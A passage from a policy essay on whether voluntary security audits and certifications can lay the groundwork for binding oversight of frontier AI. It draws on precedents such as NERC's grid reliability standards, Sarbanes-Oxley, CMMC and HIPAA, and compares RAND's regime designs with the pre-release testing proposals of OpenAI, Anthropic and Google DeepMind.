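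### Would clearer labels help?

Auditors can fairly answer that their documents already state what they cover, and that buyers who skipped those pages chose to do so. On this view, the remedy is a clearer statement of scope.

FedRAMP replaced the word "authorization" with "certification". In the January 2026 proposal that led to the change, it reported that some security officials adopted services believing that FedRAMP or another agency was watching over them, sometimes without reading the package. FedRAMP also said that its levels "do not indicate the security of the cloud service overall". The levels show only how much assessment material an agency will find.

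FedRAMP made the change on 4 May. Since July, its Marketplace has clearly marked services under a corrective action plan, and since 21 October it has distinguished pilot certifications from full ones. This information is useful to buyers and takes almost no effort to display.

The new words are less certain to change how people behave. "Certification" sounds at least as reassuring as "authorization", and a Class C badge looks like a grade. FedRAMP could test this by asking providers how many agencies opened the security package before approving a service, and comparing the months before and after May.

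Earlier warnings didn't achieve much. TRUSTe's terms forbade visitors to rely on its certifications, but the company advertised its seal by quoting a customer who said it "built confidence" and increased registrations. The cover report on GCC High included advice that agencies study the package carefully, which is little use to an agency with nobody qualified to do so. Scope statements help readers who have the time and skill to act on them, but those readers were already the least likely to be misled.

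Even a buyer who understands what a certificate covers may not care about the risks it leaves out. A bank that buys an AI service wants to know whether its customers' data will be safe, and a SOC 2 report is decent evidence of that. If the developer's next model helps someone start an epidemic, nearly all the harm will fall on people who have nothing to do with the bank. The bank could still buy the service, and it would be unreasonable to expect its purchasing department to protect everyone else.

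Clearer labels are more promising for policymakers, who do have a responsibility to those other people and are few enough to brief properly. The most useful change might be to state on the first page what the auditors left out. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could include a line such as "The auditors did not test what these models can do or whether their safeguards withstand attack." A legislator's assistant could understand that quickly, though a developer paying for the certificate may not want to include it.

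## When earlier audit regimes became the base for binding oversight

Optimists about routine audits expect companies to adopt voluntary checks, and lawmakers to later build binding oversight on the standards, records and trained people those checks produce. Something like this has happened several times in the United States, but lawmakers had to add a good deal each time, and they often acted only after a disaster.

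### Electricity after the 2003 blackout

The American power grid is the clearest case of voluntary standards becoming law. In November 1965, a blackout cut off 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A 1967 bill in Congress proposed a council to coordinate the industry. The bill failed, and in June 1968 the utilities founded their own body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). According to NERC's *Milestones*, American utilities followed the organization's guides voluntarily until 2007.

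NERC's board declared in 1992 that compliance should be mandatory, but it had no power to enforce it. After two large blackouts in 1996, some western utilities signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards. In 1997, two expert panels called for federal legislation. Congress passed it only after the blackout of 14 August 2003, when 50 million people lost power.

Investigators found that the 2003 blackout involved seven violations of NERC's voluntary standards. They also found that its causes were strikingly similar to those of earlier blackouts, and U.S. Department of Energy (2004) lists inadequate tree trimming among them. So the industry had already written down at least some of the right precautions, but nobody could make a utility take them.

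The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 made compliance compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million a day. NERC became the enforcement body, supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC had spent 2004 turning its old guides into 90 measurable standards, so it had a lot to reuse. The first binding standards took effect on 18 June 2007, 22 months after the act, which would have been very fast for a regulator starting from scratch.

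FERC (2007) approved 83 of the standards but demanded significant improvements to 56 of those, and it left another 24 pending until it had more information. It evidently preferred enforcing flawed standards to waiting for better ones.

The move to binding rules also showed how poorly voluntary compliance had worked. Before the deadline, NERC encouraged companies to report their own violations and promised no penalties if they fixed the problems on time. Companies reported about 5,079 violations, according to NERC (2009). The regional bodies that handle enforcement later dismissed about 2,071 of these, leaving roughly 3,000 among 1,865 registered organisations. In 2008, the first full year of binding rules, the regional bodies recorded 1,285 active violations. The lower count doesn't prove that compliance improved, because the amnesty had given companies a reason to report everything they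 could find.

Four decades of voluntary standards hadn't produced enough auditors either. The regional bodies carried out about 150 on-site audits in 2008. At that rate, auditors would visit each organisation about once every 12 years. The regional bodies reported staff shortages and backlogs, and NERC had to train more than 150 lead auditors and compliance staff that year.

Trees provide a rough test of whether the binding rules made the grid more reliable. One of NERC's standards requires utilities to keep vegetation away from major lines, and NERC's *Vegetation-Related Transmission Outage Report* (2009) counts the outages on lines of 230 kilovolts and above that trees caused by growing into them:

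| Year | Outages |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 7 |
| 2005 | 15 |
| 2006 | 9 |
| 2007 (binding from June) | 15 |
| 2008 | 11 |
| 2009 (to September) | 3 |

The number of tree-related outages changed little in the first 18 months under the rules, then fell sharply. If outages had continued at their 2004 to 2008 average of 11.4 a year, spread evenly over the year, the chance of three or fewer in nine months would have been about 3%. The improvement was probably real, but the rules may not have been the only cause, since utilities had their own reasons to trim trees after 2003. It also wasn't permanent. NERC's *On the Need for Rigorous Vegetation Management* (2010) warned of three new cases within a short time, two of them involving trees directly under the lines.

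Steve Huntoon, an energy lawyer who has represented large power companies, argues that mandatory standards have had "little measurable impact on reliability" overall. He thinks standards can prevent relatively few outages. His view is compatible with the figures on trees, because a rule can work well on the type of failure it covers and still make little difference to total outages.

Penalties under NERC's programme have been modest. Power Magazine puts them at about $47.8 million by the end of 2016, or around $5 million a year across the industry, plus further penalties imposed jointly with FERC. The magazine also describes the industry's anger at the time it took to produce and archive evidence of compliance. AI developers already keep such evidence for their security controls under SOC 2, which could spare them some of that work.

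### Company accounts after Enron

Congress first required internal controls at public companies in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, after hundreds of companies had admitted making questionable payments. The act banned bribes to foreign officials and required companies to keep accurate books and maintain accounting controls, such as a second signature on large payments. But companies didn't have to publish an assessment of those controls or have an auditor give an opinion on them. In 1992, a group of accounting and finance associations known as COSO published a voluntary framework for judging internal control.

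The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 and the telephone company WorldCom in July 2002, both after huge accounting frauds. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited both companies. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within days of WorldCom's bankruptcy.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act built on the controls that companies already had to maintain, which most companies assessed using the COSO framework. Congress mainly added independence and personal responsibility. Chief executives have to certify the accounts, and management has to assess the controls every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on the controls. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, instead of the managers who prepare the accounts. The act also created a public inspector of auditors, the PCAOB, because Congress no longer trusted accountants to oversee public-company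 audits through peer review, which SOC 2 still relies on.

We can't reliably compare compliance before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because companies didn't have to publish assessments of their internal controls before it. The cost was high enough that in 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller public companies from having to get an auditor's opinion on those controls.

The comparison between the two laws is the most useful one for frontier AI. Companies had a legal duty to maintain controls for 24 years before Enron collapsed, but it didn't prevent the fraud. Controls are weak protection against the executives who run them, and an auditor who depends on those executives may not object. A SOC 2 report has much the same weakness if the danger is that the developer's leaders will rush a release.

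A binding law can also strengthen routine audits. Sarbanes-Oxley greatly increased demand for audits of outside service providers, such as payroll firms, because an error at one of them could corrupt a client's accounts. Today's SOC reports grew out of those audits. People who expect routine audits to lead to binding oversight of frontier AI may sometimes have the order backwards.

### Defence contractors who vouched for themselves

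The Defense Department requires contractors who hold sensitive but unclassified information to follow a NIST security standard with 110 requirements. At first, it let them attest to their own compliance. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the department's inspector general audited a sample in 2019 and found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication, handled known vulnerabilities poorly and protected the information weakly.

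The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its first version still allowed some self-attestation, but the current one requires many contractors to get an independent assessment before they can win a contract. The department published the final rule in October 2024 and began phasing the requirement into contracts in November 2025, so it is too early for a good comparison of compliance before and after.

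CMMC kept the 110 requirements for most contractors with sensitive information and changed who checks them. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that certification would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. It left out the cost of putting the controls in place, reasoning that contractors already had a duty to do so. That is reasonable, but a company that had signed the attestation without doing the work faced a much larger bill. Mitch and colleagues report that security rules have put some small firms off defence work altogether. Leading AI developers could afford such costs, though a start-up trying to join them might struggle.

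CMMC is probably the most encouraging of these precedents for frontier AI, because the Defense Department tightened its rules after an audit rather than a catastrophe. The department had two advantages, an inspector general who could examine contractors without waiting for them to hire an assessor and the power, as the customer, to refuse to sign a contract.

### Medical devices and direct reuse of an ISO standard

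The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further and put an ISO standard into law. Since 2 February 2026, its quality rule for medical devices has incorporated ISO 13485, the international management system standard for device makers. Many manufacturers already followed that standard to sell abroad, so they were maintaining two overlapping sets of procedures. The FDA made the change mainly to bring American rules into line with those of other countries, not in response to a scandal.

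A legislature could adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for AI developers in the same way the FDA made the text of ISO 13485 part of its rules. The FDA does not accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of its own inspections. Its inspectors also gained access to internal audit and management review reports, which the old rule had generally kept from them. With the same access, an AI regulator could learn much more from a developer's ISO/IEC 42001 work than from a one-page certificate.

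The comparison is limited because the FDA's oversight didn't grow out of voluntary certification. The agency had regulated manufacturers' quality systems for decades before it adopted the ISO standard. It also reviews the riskiest devices before they can be sold, so a pacemaker company with excellent procedures still has to show that its pacemaker works. The equivalent for frontier AI would be to audit the company's management against ISO/IEC 42001 and test the model separately.

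### Health records and chemical plants

Routine compliance doesn't always lead to strong oversight. HIPAA, the 1996 US health privacy law, covers more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related organisations. In the early years of enforcement, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on their self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures, including organisations without basic safeguards for electronic records.

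The department learned much the same thing as the Defense Department, but its oversight remained weak. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, falling to 60 people at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. If those 60 each examined one organisation a week, they would need more than 300 years to examine a million. In 2024, the department's inspector general concluded that its audits were still too narrow to properly assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

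There are far fewer frontier AI developers than doctors' surgeries, so their number alone need not overwhelm a regulator. But each developer would take much longer to examine, and a legislature can cut a small agency's staff as easily as a large one's.

The chemical-facility programme, CFATS, failed in a different way. It required high-risk plants to meet 18 security standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Each plant wrote its own security plan, which government staff reviewed. The programme had legal force, a tiered approach to risk and inspectors who worked with the plants, all of which people now recommend for AI. But an independent review in 2020 found that the government hadn't updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce the rules.

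Plants may well have kept the capacity they built under the programme, such as fences, plans and trained staff, but after 2023 the government could no longer require any of it. A frontier AI law with an expiry date could end the same way, however good the developers' documents were by then.

### What RAND drew from these regimes

Mitch and colleagues studied these regimes, apart from company accounts and medical devices, to work out how the United States might secure frontier AI. The text of their RAND Corporation report refers to seven cases, but its opening list has eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified information, defence contractors, FedRAMP, health records and payment cards. A later table comparing the cases leaves out FedRAMP, even though one of the report's main proposals is to extend it.

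They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few were current employees of AI developers, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

They conclude that a working regime has four elements:

- leadership with enough authority, money and expertise
- clear security requirements
- independent verification
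- enforcement, through penalties, loss of a benefit or bad publicity

The historical cases fit this list fairly well. NERC had leadership and requirements before 2005 but no enforcement, the Defense Department had requirements but hardly any verification before CMMC, and HIPAA's regulator lacked staff. Routine audits of AI developers supply some requirements and some verification. Customers provide a little enforcement, but not over catastrophic risk.

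Mitch and colleagues report that they couldn't draw firm conclusions about which regimes produce the best security, because too little public data exists on how secure the regulated organisations are. Their four elements are therefore better supported as an account of how to get companies to comply than of how to make them secure.

### Three designs for AI security

The RAND report sketches three regimes for AI developers.

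| | Government-enforced standards | FedRAMP extension | Industry-led certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | New act of Congress | White House policy and procurement rules | Agreement among members |
| Who takes part | Developers above computing thresholds | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Developers that choose to join |
| Who checks | Government inspectors and independent penetration testers | Accredited assessor chosen by the developer | Accredited outside auditor |
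| Security level sought | About SL3 to SL4 | SL1 to SL3 at Low, SL4 at Moderate, SL5 at High | Set by members |
| Strongest sanction | Fines, or a halt to training or release | Loss of federal authorisation | Loss of certificate, with publicity |

The FedRAMP extension would reuse the most from routine audits. A developer can currently offer a model to agencies through an authorised cloud service without applying the full set of controls to the machines on which it builds the model, and the extension addresses this gap. A FedRAMP office would choose a level based on the data the model will handle and the decisions it will inform. The developer would write a security plan, an accredited assessor would test the developer's security, and the office would decide whether to authorise the model. Authorisation might last two years, with regular scans, incident reports and a reassessment after any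 major change.

A developer that has been through FedRAMP would find most of these steps familiar, and so would its assessor. The government could also start without waiting for Congress. These are considerable advantages if AI is moving faster than legislation.

But the level depends on how agencies use the model, and is a poor guide to how dangerous the model would be if somebody stole it. An agency might use the world's most capable model to sort job applications. The developer could then qualify at the Low level, which in RAND's scheme requires no more than SL3, even though a foreign intelligence service would want those weights as much as if the model were analysing military secrets. The office could fix this by also basing the level on the model's capabilities. However, stricter requirements might drive some developers out of government work, and the extension would not bind a developer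 that doesn't sell to the government.

Developers couldn't opt out of the government-enforced design. It would put models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in the top tier, have government staff carry out inspections, and fine developers at least $10 million for the worst violations, with further penalties for each day the violations continue. Mitch and colleagues rate it highest for security, even though the table shows the FedRAMP extension reaching a higher standard, SL5. A lower standard that covers every leading developer could easily protect more than a higher one that only some accept.

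The industry-led design resembles NERC before 2005 in that members write the standards and accept the findings. Mitch and colleagues think that developers would take more ownership of rules they wrote themselves and keep them up to date. They also expect lenient standards and weak incentives to join. NERC's history supports the second expectation, though its members eventually wrote standards that a government could enforce.

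All three designs concern the security of models and the systems around them, so a regulator would need a separate regime to test what the models can do.

### Who would test the models?

By July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release, and all cited older regulators as examples, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They disagreed about how much power the outsiders should have.

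| Proposal | Who would test | Could a failed test stop a release? | Main thing it reuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | A federal centre, with yearly private audits of the developer | No | State frontier laws and existing voluntary testing |
| Anthropic, June | A federal regime modelled on aviation | Yes | The approach of the Federal Aviation Administration |
| Demis Hassabis, July | A new standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Yes, once the tests become compulsory | The structure of Wall Street's self-regulator |

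OpenAI proposes that Congress turn the state frontier laws into a federal framework that overrides the states. It also proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests some models by agreement with developers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says many "building blocks" already exist, and lists voluntary commitments, CAISI's tests, the EU Code and state laws, but not SOC 2, ISO or FedRAMP.

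Experienced SOC 2 firms could still do a fair amount of the work in one part of OpenAI's plan, which would have large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their internal controls, their governance and whether they follow their own frontier frameworks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the plan assumes a private assessment industry that does not yet exist. She suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be quicker and more independent. She is right about the people who test models, but probably too pessimistic about those who check records, because accounting firms already employ many of them.

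Khan also points out that CAISI would have a deadline for finishing its pre-release tests, and that a developer could go ahead with the release if CAISI missed it. The strength of the rule would then depend on CAISI's staffing. FedRAMP's long queues suggest that CAISI might fall behind if Congress gave it the duty without enough staff, except that a delay at CAISI would let the product through.

Anthropic published its plan eight days after OpenAI's. According to Khan, Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. An ISO certificate would do little to help an aviation-style regulator make that decision, although the regulator might use existing audits to check how a developer keeps its records.

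*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* gives the most detailed proposal for the new institution. Its author, Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. A model would count as frontier-class if it scored high enough on a set of benchmarks. Its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, for tests in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception.

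Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update them perhaps every quarter. If the risks became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Almost everything Hassabis proposes would be new. He doesn't mention SOC 2, ISO certificates or FedRAMP. His proposal would encourage the developers he calls Frontier Labs to maintain strong internal cybersecurity, though, and a routine audit could provide some evidence of that. He also hopes a network of third-party auditors will help with the tests, but they would need METR's skills more than those of a SOC 2 firm.

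His plan follows NERC's path from voluntary to compulsory checks. Once the tests had proved effective, they would become a condition of selling in the American market. He says this could happen quickly, but he sets no date and doesn't say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. NERC's board asked for binding rules in 1992 and didn't get them until 2007, so a deadline for ending the voluntary phase would be a sensible addition.

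### Could existing certificates delay stronger rules?

The most serious historical objection to voluntary schemes is that they can displace better oversight. Legislators have little time, and a problem seems less urgent when an industry body is already handling it. A committee may move on to another subject if a developer can show it several certificates.

The history of electricity regulation gives this objection some support. The 1967 bill prompted utilities to form their own council, NERC, and Congress then left reliability to them for decades. After New York's blackout in 1977, Congress gave the federal government power to propose standards, but only voluntary ones, and the government never used that power. NERC may have made a binding law seem unnecessary. But the bill might have failed anyway, and from 1992 NERC itself was asking for enforceable rules.

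A voluntary scheme helps later oversight only if the time it saves the regulator exceeds any delay it causes in passing the law. NERC's standards probably saved FERC a few years of drafting after 2005. If NERC's existence had also delayed the law by ten years, the public would have had binding rules sooner without it, though the voluntary standards presumably prevented some blackouts in the meantime. Nobody can measure the delay, since nobody knows when the law would have passed without NERC.

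There is little sign so far of such a delay for AI. The existing frontier laws passed despite the certificates, and the leading developers now propose more oversight than they provide. None of the three proposals cites a SOC 2 report as a reason to leave models untested.

A weak federal law could be a bigger obstacle than any certificate. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws with immediate effect, years before CAISI had working methods for measuring loss of control or self-improving AI. In the meantime, developers would have weaker duties than they do today. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal tests were running.

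Congress could also order an audit like the inspector general's that led to CMMC. Government testers could visit each developer, check a few security claims from its published framework and publish a summary of the failures. They wouldn't need a finished standard for frontier AI, because they would be checking promises the developers had already made.
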